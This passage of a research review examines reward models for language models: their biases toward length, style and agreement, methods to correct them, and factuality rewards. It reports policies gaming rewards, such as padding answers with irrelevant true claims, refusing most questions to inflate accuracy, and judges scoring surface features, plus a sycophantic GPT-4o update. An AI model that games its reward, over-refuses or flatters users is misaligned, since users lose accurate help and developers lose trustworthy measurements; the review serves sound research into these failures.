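The episode is good evidence that a reward based on users' approval can contribute to a serious change in a deployed model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence about factual accuracy. Neither account includes the model's error rate before or after the update, and most of the harms that OpenAI lists concern emotions and personal decisions. A model that endorses whatever users believe will presumably confirm some false beliefs, but the updated model's answers to ordinary factual questions may have been as accurate as before.

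The new signal also differed from the preference labels in standard RLHF because it came from users rating replies to their own messages. Those users have more reason to enjoy agreement than a paid annotator comparing two answers to a stranger's question. Chandna and colleagues, who draw the same distinction, accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed models to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how often training on annotators' feedback does so.

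## Can the reward model be corrected?

Developers can try to correct a reward model by improving its training data, changing the loss or editing the finished model. Better data has brought by far the largest gains on benchmarks. Repairs that target a single surface feature often succeed on tests of that feature, but a policy trained with the repaired reward model may still become less accurate.

### Better labels where the model fails

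The failure rate on RM-Bench fell sharply in 2025, mostly because of data curation. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and reduced them to 26 million in two stages.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Language models described each pair: the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a user would want from a good answer, and how to judge these two answers in particular. Human annotators then checked some of the pairs and their descriptions. They had to use a search engine whenever a task involved checking facts. For code, they had a language model run the program. They could consult language models on any task, but had to make the final decision themselves.

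In this stage, the human labels served mainly to test the reward model. Each round, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, then tested it on the pairs that people had checked. Next they searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those it handled badly. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human's choice, the number of similar pairs retrieved was

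8 if p ≤ 0.5, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, otherwise.

Each pair that the model ranked wrongly led to eight new pairs, a pair with p = 0.6 to four, and a pair with p = 0.95 to one. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. A correction that one annotator made using a search engine could therefore affect the labels of many pairs that nobody had read.

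The second stage used no human labour. The best reward model from the first stage scored the remaining tens of millions of pairs. If its scores matched the existing label with high confidence, the pair stayed in the data without further checks. Language models relabelled other pairs, and a second reward model, trained only on human-checked data, helped determine which to keep.

If the first-stage reward model overrates polished answers, this filter will keep pairs in which the labeller chose a polished wrong answer, because the model will also score that answer well above the other. The finished models still penalise padding and often favour answers that defer to mistaken users.

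### Reweighting the pairs one already has

Patterning keeps the same preference pairs but changes how much each one counts in training. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied it to their Gemma 2 9B reward model, which strongly favoured elaborate answers.

They first sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model that still fitted the training data well. For each version, they recorded the loss on every training pair and on each split of RM-Bench. From these they calculated a "susceptibility" for each combination of pair and split:

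susceptibility = −covariance(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss).

If the versions that do unusually well on a pair also tend to do well on the hard split, where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. Giving that pair more weight should then lower the loss on the hard split.

The researchers then aimed to raise the loss on the easy split and lower it on the normal and hard splits. They wanted a higher loss on the easy split because some of the model's accuracy there came from its preference for elaborate answers. They solved for the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should have this effect, scaled it up and retrained the model. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

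| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, three losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, fifteen losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the three-loss target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard split and fell by 14.0 on the easy split, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The gain on the hard split was very uneven, with accuracy rising from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat questions but only from 29.1% to 29.4% on programming questions.

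Patterning also lowered accuracy on harmless requests that a chatbot should help with, from 96.3% to 52.2% on the easy split. The researchers traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. They may teach a model to prefer long answers, but they also teach it not to refuse reasonable requests. Resetting their weights to 1 recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy and kept the gain on the hard split.

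The fifteen-loss target treats five kinds of question separately on each split. It avoided the collapse on harmless requests but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, so the gain on the hard split shows that the researchers could steer the model towards a benchmark, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would do on new questions. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although the researchers also consulted it when choosing their settings. The model's score on RewardBench 2 fell with both targets.

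Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. The resulting weights also raised scores on the hard split by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model.

### Less bias or better judgement?

A rough calculation helps to compare patterning with Skywork's curation. It assumes that the reward margins on RM-Bench follow a Gaussian distribution, with an average of c standard deviations on the normal split, where the styles match. It also assumes that a more elaborate style adds s, so the average is c + s on the easy split and c − s on the hard one. The accuracy on the normal split gives c, and the difference between the easy and hard splits gives s. The fit has a small mismatch because there are three accuracies and only two unknowns.

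| Reward model | c (correctness) | s (style) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning with three losses | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 1.64 | 0.39 |

Patterning removed about two thirds of the style effect and left the correctness effect almost unchanged. From the older Skywork model to the newer one, the style effect fell by about 40% and the correctness effect grew to two and a half times its former size. The newer model therefore does better on the hard split mainly because it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better, and only partly because style affects its scores less.

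The calculation averages over very different kinds of question, so the exact values mean little. But the contrast is large, and it is consistent with how the methods differ. Patterning adds no new facts to the data, whereas Skywork added millions of pairs and corrected many labels.

### Changing the training objective

Other methods try to teach the reward model which differences between answers should matter. CROME (Srivastava et al., 2025) does this with artificial pairs of answers. A language model identifies the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to change one quality at a time. Other pairs, labeled "tie", differ mainly in surface features.

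Take the question about the capital of Australia. One artificial pair could be:

- "The capital of Australia is Canberra."
- "The capital of Australia is Sydney."

Only the fact differs, so the label favours Canberra, and the reward model can fit this label only by responding to the fact. In a second pair, both answers say Canberra, but one opens with "Great question!" and adds a friendly closing line. This pair is a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, a natural loss for a tie is

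loss = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ).

The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the two versions score equally (Δ = 0). If the reward model scores the friendly version 1.2 higher, the loss is 0.86, and training shrinks the gap. In ordinary preference data, a friendly correct answer might be preferred to a blunt wrong one, and it would be unclear whether friendliness or correctness was the reason. The two artificial pairs separate these explanations.

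Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite a proof by Moya and colleagues (2026) that, in a simplified model of preference learning, adding ties between equally good answers reduces reliance on surface features without weakening what the model learns about quality. They also note that Srivastava and colleagues did not test CROME on RM-Bench, so its effect there can't be compared with patterning's.

The artificial labels are only as accurate as the language model that writes the pairs. If that model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will insert the error when revising an answer to improve it, and the reward model will learn the error from an unusually clear example.

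Ye and colleagues propose PRISM, a method that handles several shortcuts together. It adds terms to the training objective to make the reward depend less on features such as length or tone. Methods based on factored representations instead divide the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. Only one part is used to compute the score. The other is meant to absorb features such as length and flattery.

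Both methods still learn from the preference labels, so "causal" can only mean causing the labellers' choices. If labellers choose long answers because they like them, length is one of those causes, and a method that keeps only the causes would correctly keep it. To remove the effect of length, someone has to decide that it shouldn't count or supply labels that don't depend on it.

Changes to the loss have not yet matched the gains from better data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared several reward models built from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The original 2024 Skywork version had the best average over seven benchmarks, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. The researchers limit this conclusion to that family of models. The result doesn't rule out further gains from combining a method such as CROME with well-curated data.

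### Removing a direction from a finished model

A developer who has only the finished reward model can edit its internal activations without retraining it. Fein and colleagues do this with a difference-of-means probe, the technique that failed to separate helpful from harmful agreement with the user.

To build a probe for verbosity, they ran the reward model on verbose and concise correct solutions to the same maths problems. They recorded the activations at each solution's last token and scaled the difference between the two group averages to length one. This gives a direction p that points from concise towards verbose. For any new answer with activations h, they then removed the component along p:

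h_new = h − α (p · h) p.

With α = 1, the new activations contain nothing along p. In most scalar reward models the score is a weighted sum of the activations, w · h, so the edit changes it to

new score = old score − α (p · h)(w · p).

Suppose that w · p = −0.4, so the model penalises verbosity, and that p · h is 1 for a concise solution and 4 for a padded one. The penalty lowers the concise solution's score by 0.4 points and the padded solution's by 1.6. The edit adds these amounts back, so the padded solution gains 1.2 points relative to the concise one. If w · p is positive, the same formula removes a bonus for verbosity, so it can correct reward models with either bias.

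This worked for length, hedging and position. The length edit narrowed the gap in accuracy between concise and verbose correct solutions, for the old reward model that favoured verbosity and for newer ones that penalised it. After the hedging edit, all five reward models preferred direct answers on questions they ranked correctly and preferred hedged answers on questions they ranked wrongly, as they should. The position edit clearly reduced the differences between option positions in three of the five models.

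The strength α must be chosen carefully when the direction also carries useful information. With probes for stated confidence, the correlation between correctness and the preferred confidence rating rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen model at α = 1, but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with all the main edits combined. Fein and colleagues call the edited models "non-inferior", but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

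In best-of-N selection with 64 attempts at each school maths problem, the length edit raised the average accuracy of the selected answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The newer reward models' scores had almost no correlation with length among ordinary attempts at a problem, so the edit had little length bias to remove. Repairing a large bias on specially padded answers may therefore make little difference to the answers a policy normally gives.

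Fein and colleagues consider a linear edit unsuitable for sensitivity to model style, as well as for agreement with the user. They argue that style is entangled with content and that its effect on the reward depends on the prompt.

SteerRM (Sun and colleagues, 2026) also edits the activations of a trained reward model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, most of which ideally correspond to one recognisable property. SteerRM finds the features that respond to Markdown formatting and suppresses them. Wang, Donoway and Murfet report that, in its best main result, SteerRM gained 10.3 points on RM-Bench's hard split, lost 5.5 on the easy split and barely changed on the normal one (−0.2). When Sun and colleagues used samples from RM-Bench itself to find the features, the gain on the hard split reached 13.2 points on another reward model.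 As with patterning, the near-zero change on the normal split suggests that the reward model became less biased but no better at recognising correct answers.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Surface features tend to occur together. Long answers may hedge more, for instance, so a policy that learns to write shorter answers may also drop its hedges. Lamparth and colleagues examine this problem in *Reward Bias Substitution*, their term for a repair that reduces a policy's reliance on one surface feature but shifts another, without improving true quality.

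A simplified version of their mathematical example shows how this works. Describe each answer by its length, confidence and true quality, and suppose that these follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviation 1 among the reference policy's answers. Let the reward be

reward = a × length + b × confidence + w × quality.

Under a KL penalty with weight β, the optimal policy shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Let ρ be the correlation of length with confidence, and τ its correlation with quality. Deleting the length term then changes the policy's averages by

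change in confidence = −ρ × a / β,

change in quality = −τ × a / β.

If a = 0.5, β = 1, ρ = −0.3 and τ = 0.2, removing the reward for length raises average confidence by 0.15 and lowers quality by 0.10. Confidence rises even though the coefficient b is unchanged, because the reward for length had been keeping it down. If τ is −0.2 instead, the same repair raises quality by 0.10.

The correlations ρ and τ describe the policy's answers, so a fixed test set doesn't reveal them. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four reference policies for which the reward model, the repair and every possible test-set score are the same. With the first policy, the repair succeeds. With the second, it improves quality but also shifts another surface feature. With the third, it causes substitution, and with the fourth it overcorrects, meaning that quality falls without a shift in another surface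 feature. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer would not distinguish these cases. The proof shows that a repair can fail without the test scores revealing it, but not how often this happens.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test the idea, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on rewards from the Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama model. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. For every 100 tokens, they subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 from the reward, and ran each setting four times.

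| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions did not change, and the experiment detected no change in sycophancy. A developer who monitored only length and exam scores would have concluded that the penalty worked.

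The length penalty caused the large fall in factual accuracy, since the policy trained without it kept its original accuracy. Why the penalty had this effect is less certain. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, and a policy pushed to be brief may answer less accurately for other reasons, such as leaving out useful reasoning. The researchers also chose a fixed penalty instead of estimating the reward model's length bias. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a crude length penalty can harm accuracy, but weaker evidence about a carefully fitted correction.

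### Why a bias can return under best-of-N

A correction can remove the correlation between length and reward across a whole test set and still leave, or even create, a bias among answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model is indifferent to length within each prompt, but gives higher scores to the answers to a question that needs longer ones:

| Answer | Words | Original score | Score after subtracting 0.5 per 100 words |
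|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, shorter | 100 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 1, longer | 120 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Prompt 2, shorter | 400 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2, longer | 420 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Across all four answers, the original score rises by about 0.5 per 100 words, so the correction subtracts that amount. This reduces the correlation between score and length from nearly 1 to −0.07, but it also makes best-of-N, which compares only answers to the same prompt, select the shorter answer every time. Before the correction, best-of-N favored neither shorter nor longer answers.

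Huang and colleagues (2025) published a correction that fits a smooth curve to the relation between reward and length, then subtracts it from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues found that on AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across the test set from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models all favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On school maths problems, the same four favoured longer answers more strongly than before. For one reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N selection on these problems fell by 3.6 points.

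The probe did better on this test. Fein and colleagues report that it reduced the average within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models. They had to build new probes from AlpacaEval prompts because the relevant direction depends partly on the kind of text.

### Do these failures undermine the gains from curation?

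Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the policy's answers, but their evaluations did not measure the other surface features that might have shifted. The review's standard is strict, so a correction that does not meet it may still work well.

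This criticism applies less to Skywork's curation than to a length penalty, because the curation did not target a single feature. Skywork's reward models improved on style-matched pairs, on factual questions from new users and in best-of-N selection on problems with known answers. Replacing one surface bias with another would be unlikely to produce all of these gains.

But a large gain on reward model benchmarks may not make the policy more factually accurate. In the length experiment, training on Skywork's rewards without any penalty did not change the policy's accuracy on TriviaQA. This result comes from one small policy and one short training run, and most of the training prompts probably did not test factual recall.

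Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction with best-of-N or a short training run on at least two reference policies. Developers should measure changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Measuring correctness requires questions with known answers, which developers could also use to compute the reward itself.

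## Does rewarding checked facts avoid the problem?

For a question with a known answer, developers can ignore preferences and reward the policy for answering correctly. This removes most of the problem for short factual questions. It works less well for long answers, because every claim can pass a program's check even when the claims don't answer the question. Some questions also have no known answer to check against.

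### Where the truth comes from

| Reward | Source of truth | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Reference answer | Rejects correct answers in different words |
| Judge model with a reference | Reference answer | Misjudges whether two answers mean the same |
| Claim checking | Retrieved text | Rejects true claims that the search doesn't support, and accepts irrelevant ones |
| Reward model that reasons before scoring | Human labels in training, the model's own knowledge and any documents supplied | Reaches a verdict for reasons that have little to do with correctness |

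A reward based on a reference answer is usually 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward margin is then negative only if the checker rejects a correct answer and accepts a wrong one to the same question. If the reference is "Canberra" and the checker requires an exact match, "The city of Canberra" wrongly gets 0, but "Sydney" also gets 0, so the margin is zero.

### Short factual answers

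In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used rewards of this kind to train three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The models had to answer factual questions briefly, without looking anything up or writing out any reasoning. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with the reference answer. The researchers removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training questions, so memorising those facts couldn't raise the test score.

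The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google.

| Policy | Before training | After exact-match reward | After judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 32.1% | 46.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% | 24.2% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 25.1% | 34.1% |

The judge reward raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points, while the exact-match reward raised it by only 1 to 4. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to correct answers in unexpected wording. Exact match scores these answers as wrong, so the policy rarely receives a reward to learn from.

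The same judge graded the test, so the policies might have learned to exploit its mistakes. To check this, the researchers compared its verdicts with human ones on 200 answers, half from before training and half from after. The judge accepted none of the 80 answers that people marked wrong. This is good evidence against exploitation, although with a sample of that size, the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be as high as about 4%.

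The judge rejected some correct answers, but fewer after training. People marked 56 of the 100 answers from before training correct, and the judge accepted 45. They marked 64 of the answers from after training correct, and the judge accepted 59. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from clearer wording. If these rates held for Llama on Natural Questions, its real gain would be about 13 points instead of 16, which is still large.

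Correct labels alone did not produce these gains. When the researchers trained the models with DPO, using the reference as the chosen answer and the model's most common wrong answer as the rejected one, accuracy on Natural Questions rose by less than two points. PPO with the judge reward did about as well as GRPO, the algorithm used for the main results. The choice of optimiser can't correct errors in the reward, but it made a large difference here to what the policies learned when the reward was accurate.

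### Why very hard questions teach little

None of this helped on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. The three models started at 4–5% and finished at 4–5%.

GRPO's update rule offers one explanation. Yang and colleagues drew a group of five answers per question and calculated an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one of the five answers is correct, its advantage is +2 and each wrong answer's is −0.5, so training makes the correct answer more likely. If all five are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. At 4% accuracy on every question, this would happen in 0.96^5 ≈ 82% of groups.

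However, training on a question can help even if the model never answered it correctly beforehand. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each training question, and the model got every answer wrong on about 18% of the questions. Training on these questions alone produced 83% of the gain from the full data, compared with 31% for an equal number of questions that the model usually got right. Each question gets 40 attempts over eight passes through the data, so a correct answer with a probability of 1 in 128 has about a 27% chance of appearing at least once. Once it appears, the reward makes it more likely to appear again.

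The lack of reward is probably not the only reason policies did not improve on SimpleQA, since policies that learned successfully from the other data sets did not improve on it either. The models may not know most of the answers. SimpleQA also had only 2,000 training questions, compared with 10,000 for Natural Questions.

The other results fit this explanation. Before training, the models needed 16 to 32 attempts to find a correct answer as often as the trained models did in one or two. With 256 attempts, the difference mostly disappeared. Training made known facts easier to recall, but there is little sign that it added new ones.

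### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography or an explanation has no single reference answer, so the usual method is to have a language model split the text into separate claims and check each one against search results. If the answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its precision is S/T.

Precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, is a poor reward on its own because a policy can raise it by making fewer claims. An answer with one safe, true claim scores 1, while an answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 0.9. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two existing alternatives. One adds terms for detail and relevance to the precision score, and the other gives a single pass-or-fail reward based on retrieved evidence.

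Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested five published methods for making language models more factual. They rebuilt each method, following its original description as closely as they could, and used it to train the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then compared the results on biographies, fact-seeking instructions and two sets of short questions.

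None of the published results reproduced in full. In the shared comparison, no method made the model substantially more factual than before training. The only two significant improvements were a gain of 0.017 in one combined score for biographies and a higher precision score that came from answers of about three words.

These results are weaker evidence against the methods than they may seem. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once and updated only a small set of added weights. They ran FactGRPO, which rewards claim-level precision, for about a tenth of its original number of steps, and its reward hardly rose. Its developers had reported that biography precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, and we can't know from the short run whether a full one would achieve that.

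The attempt to rebuild FLAME, another of the five, used a model with 70 billion parameters. FLAME applies DPO to factual questions and treats the more precise answer in each pair as the chosen one. Standard DPO, which ranked answers by how well they followed instructions, lowered the share of supported claims in biographies from 53.9% to 51.6%. FLAME's version lowered it only from 54.6% to 54.2%. Ranking by checked claims seems to have avoided most of the drop without making the model more accurate. However, a GPT-4 judge preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's only 37.7% of the time.

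### True claims that don't answer the question

Amatya and colleagues could learn more from the rewards themselves than from the short training runs. FactGRPO's main reward term is

S / (1 + T).

A biography with ten claims, six of them supported, scores 6/11 ≈ 0.55. Adding ten true statements about something else raises the score to 16/21 ≈ 0.76. The full reward includes a relevance bonus, but in the released settings this is worth at most 0.1, less than the 0.21 gained from the padding.

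One prompt asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named three famous designers. The main term gave this answer 0.93. A plain admission of ignorance would have scored 0 because it contains no claims to check. The run did not include the relevance bonus, but the bonus could not have made up the difference between the two scores.

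Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the low end of the 36–46% range among methods that wrote long answers. The experiment shows that the reward gives credit for padding, but not that the training increased it.

A checker can also reject true claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted, but only 65% of those it rejected. A policy trained with this checker will sometimes lose reward for a true statement, most likely an obscure one that the search results don't cover well.

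Some developers try to adjust for these problems. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, merges repeated claims so that each counts once, and weights them by salience. But salience here means similarity to the answer's sentences, so the weights don't measure whether a claim addresses the patient's question. A separate reward for the medical task is meant to cover that.

A policy can also exploit a reward that checks claims against documents supplied with the prompt, since a sentence copied from a document is certain to have support. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) finds that policies do this, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere.

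### Short answers and refusals

FAITH, another of the five methods, produced the three-word biographies. They had the highest precision in the comparison, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, but contained an average of 0.4 supported claims instead of 12.

FAITH's reward model probably didn't create this problem, although Amatya and colleagues list it among the cases of rewards that favour brevity. According to their own appendix, the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 during supervised fine-tuning on short answers, before the reward was used, and stayed at 3 afterwards. The reward model may have failed to correct the problem because it learned from labels that can count an incomplete answer as correct.

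KnowRL offers a clearer example of a reward that can favour saying nothing. A correct answer earns 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. If the policy is right with probability p, an attempt earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which is less than 1 whenever p is below two thirds. On difficult questions the policy therefore does best by refusing. This may be what a developer wants in medicine, but it can make a test score misleading. The released KnowRL model's accuracy on 500 SimpleQA questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because the score left out refusals. The model had gone from refusing 10% of the questions to refusing 93%, and its correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

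How often the policy refused under this reward depended on the training settings. When Amatya and colleagues followed the published settings, including an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, the policy refused only about 0.2% of the time during training. With other settings it refused almost everything.

### Fewer statements, fewer errors

Researchers at Meta found a related problem in content moderation, where a model reads a post or profile and decides whether it breaks a written policy. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for giving the right label, but not for the explanations they also had to write. The explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50.

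The measured rate of factual errors, meaning statements inconsistent with the policy text in the prompt, fell at the same time. Liu, Lu and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mostly from shorter explanations, which contain fewer statements that could be wrong. If one statement in 20 is wrong, cutting an explanation from ten statements to two lowers the expected number of errors from 0.5 to 0.1, even though each statement is just as likely to be wrong.

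They added one reward for explanations of a suitable length and another for reasoning that met a written rubric. For one model, the F1 score for detecting violations, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.49 with the length reward alone and rose to 0.61 with both. The confidence intervals overlap, and the score measures the labels rather than the explanations. Still, the case illustrates the risk of counting errors without counting statements.

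### Separating faithfulness from correctness

Another option is to keep a learned reward model but train it to examine the evidence before it gives a score. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, do this for answers based on search results. Their example is a document that gives 1949 as the year George Orwell's novel *1984* was published, and an answer that gives 1949 as the year he wrote it. He wrote it in 1948, so a reward model that only looks for agreement with the document could accept the wrong date. (Strictly, the answer also misreads the document, which makes this a less clear example than one with an error in the source.)

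Annotators gave two labels to each sentence in 8,648 answers from a Chinese search engine. The first label records whether the sentence agrees with the documents, and the second records whether it is true. A different annotator checked the truth of each sentence using web searches and other references. The two labels can occur in any combination. For example, a sentence can be faithful to an outdated document and still be false. The reward model learns to judge faithfulness first, then reason about what that implies, and then judge correctness.

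The gains in finding errors were small. The F1 score on false sentences rose from 0.319 for a reward model trained only on correctness labels to 0.338, and to 0.345 after further reinforcement learning. The best version identified the worst of about four answers to a query 37% of the time, compared with 35% for the simpler model. Even with access to the documents, the reward model missed or misjudged most errors.

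Ma and colleagues also trained policies with this reward, with a preference reward, and with both. They used GPT-4.1 to judge the results on two small test sets.

| Training reward | Search engine: fully correct answers (of 94) | Search engine: correct sentences | Public data: fully correct answers (of 100) | Public data: correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 88.8% | 66 | 90.8% |
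| Preference | 53 | 86.7% | 76 | 91.8% |
| Correctness | 50 | 88.8% | 84 | 89.5% |
| Both | 59 | 91.6% | 86 | 94.9% |

The combination did best on every measure, and the same judge rated its answers the most useful. Some of the differences were only a few answers. The researchers didn't train a policy with the simpler correctness model, so the results support adding a correctness reward but don't support judging faithfulness separately.

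### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model that writes out its reasoning lets people inspect how it reached a score. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons with human experts' reasons for the same preferences. They used GPT-5 to split the experts' explanations into separate points, and another model to count how many of those points appeared among the five reasons each tested model gave.

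OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The better response used the name and kept to the limit, and o3 checked for both. o3-mini picked the same response because it had emojis, clear labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters".

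Such a judge would probably have picked a response that had the heading but broke the limit. In reinforcement learning, the policy can then learn to include the heading because it earns the reward.

Training a Qwen3 model only on whether its verdicts were correct made its reasons worse. It matched 21% of the experts' reasons, down from 25%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang, Liu and colleagues then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so that a correct verdict with none of the experts' reasons received no reward. The share of expert reasons matched rose to 37%, and accuracy on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench was 73.4%, compared with 65.6% after training on verdicts alone.

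This is a real improvement, though GRAM-R², another generative reward model in the same comparison, scored 90.9% on those questions after training on more than a million examples. The experts' reasons are also not a list of checked facts, so a model gets credit for repeating the experts' mistake and none for spotting an error they missed. The experiment therefore measures agreement with human reasoning, which is a better guide to correctness than agreement with the verdict, but the reasoning can still be wrong.

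### Questions without a reference answer

A judge that has a reference answer only needs to check whether a response means the same thing, as "the city of Canberra" does when the reference is "Canberra". The tone or length of a one-line answer is unlikely to change its decision. In this limited setting, there is strong evidence that checked rewards make policies more accurate, provided the policy finds the correct answer at least occasionally.

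For open-ended questions, developers often replace the reference answer with a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a policy can satisfy more of the listed criteria while its answers become less precise, relevant and concise. Stronger judges reduced this problem but did not remove it, because they could apply every criterion correctly and still miss faults that the rubric didn't mention.

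Developers can add a preference reward to cover what the rubric or the fact checker leaves out, as Ma and colleagues did. If they give it too much weight, it can override the fact check, which was also the risk with user ratings in the GPT-4o update. If the search finds no evidence either way, a correct answer and a wrong one get the same factual score, and the preference reward alone determines which one the policy learns to give.

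## How far can rankings of fine-tuned models be trusted?

Developers also use reward models and judge models to compare finished language models. A team with several fine-tuned versions may release the one with the highest average reward, and some public leaderboards rank chatbots using a judge model. A reward or judge model that sometimes scores wrong answers above correct ones can still rank the more accurate language model first, but only if the difference in accuracy affects the scores more than differences in length, formatting and style do.

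### How scores become a ranking

The simplest ranking uses mean reward. Every model answers the same prompts, the evaluator scores the answers, and each model's scores are averaged. A reward model's scores have no fixed zero, but this doesn't change the ranking because it affects every model's average equally.

Win rate is the share of prompts on which one model's answer scores higher than another's. Ranking models by win rate can give a different order from ranking them by mean reward. If model A scores 0.1 above model B on 90% of prompts and 2 points below it on the rest, A has a win rate of 90% but a mean reward 0.11 lower than B's.

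*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that the number of pairs to compare grows quadratically with the number of models, so 228 models would form 25,878 pairs. Grading each answer alone avoids this growth, but the paper warns that such grades may miss subtle differences and are likely to fluctuate more than comparisons do when the judge changes. AlpacaEval instead uses GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to 805 prompts with a single set of reference answers, also written by GPT-4.

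Chatbot Arena converts its users' votes into Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. If two models have scores R_A and R_B, the expected win rate of A, with a tie counted as half a win, is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

### A small bias can reverse a ranking

Suppose an evaluator scores each answer as a × correctness + b × length, where correctness is 1 or 0. A model's average over many prompts is then

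mean score = a × accuracy + b × average length.

If model 1 is the more accurate of two models, the evaluator ranks it first only when

a × (accuracy of 1 − accuracy of 2) > b × (length of 2 − length of 1).

Let a = 1 and b = 0.05 per 100 words.

| Model | Accuracy | Average length | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100 words | 0.80 + 0.050 = 0.850 |
| 2 | 76% | 250 words | 0.76 + 0.125 = 0.885 |

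The less accurate model ranks first. Its extra 150 words add 0.075 to its score, so model 1 would need a lead of more than 7.5 percentage points in accuracy to overtake it. If the more accurate model is also the wordier one, the order is right but the gap in scores overstates its lead in accuracy.

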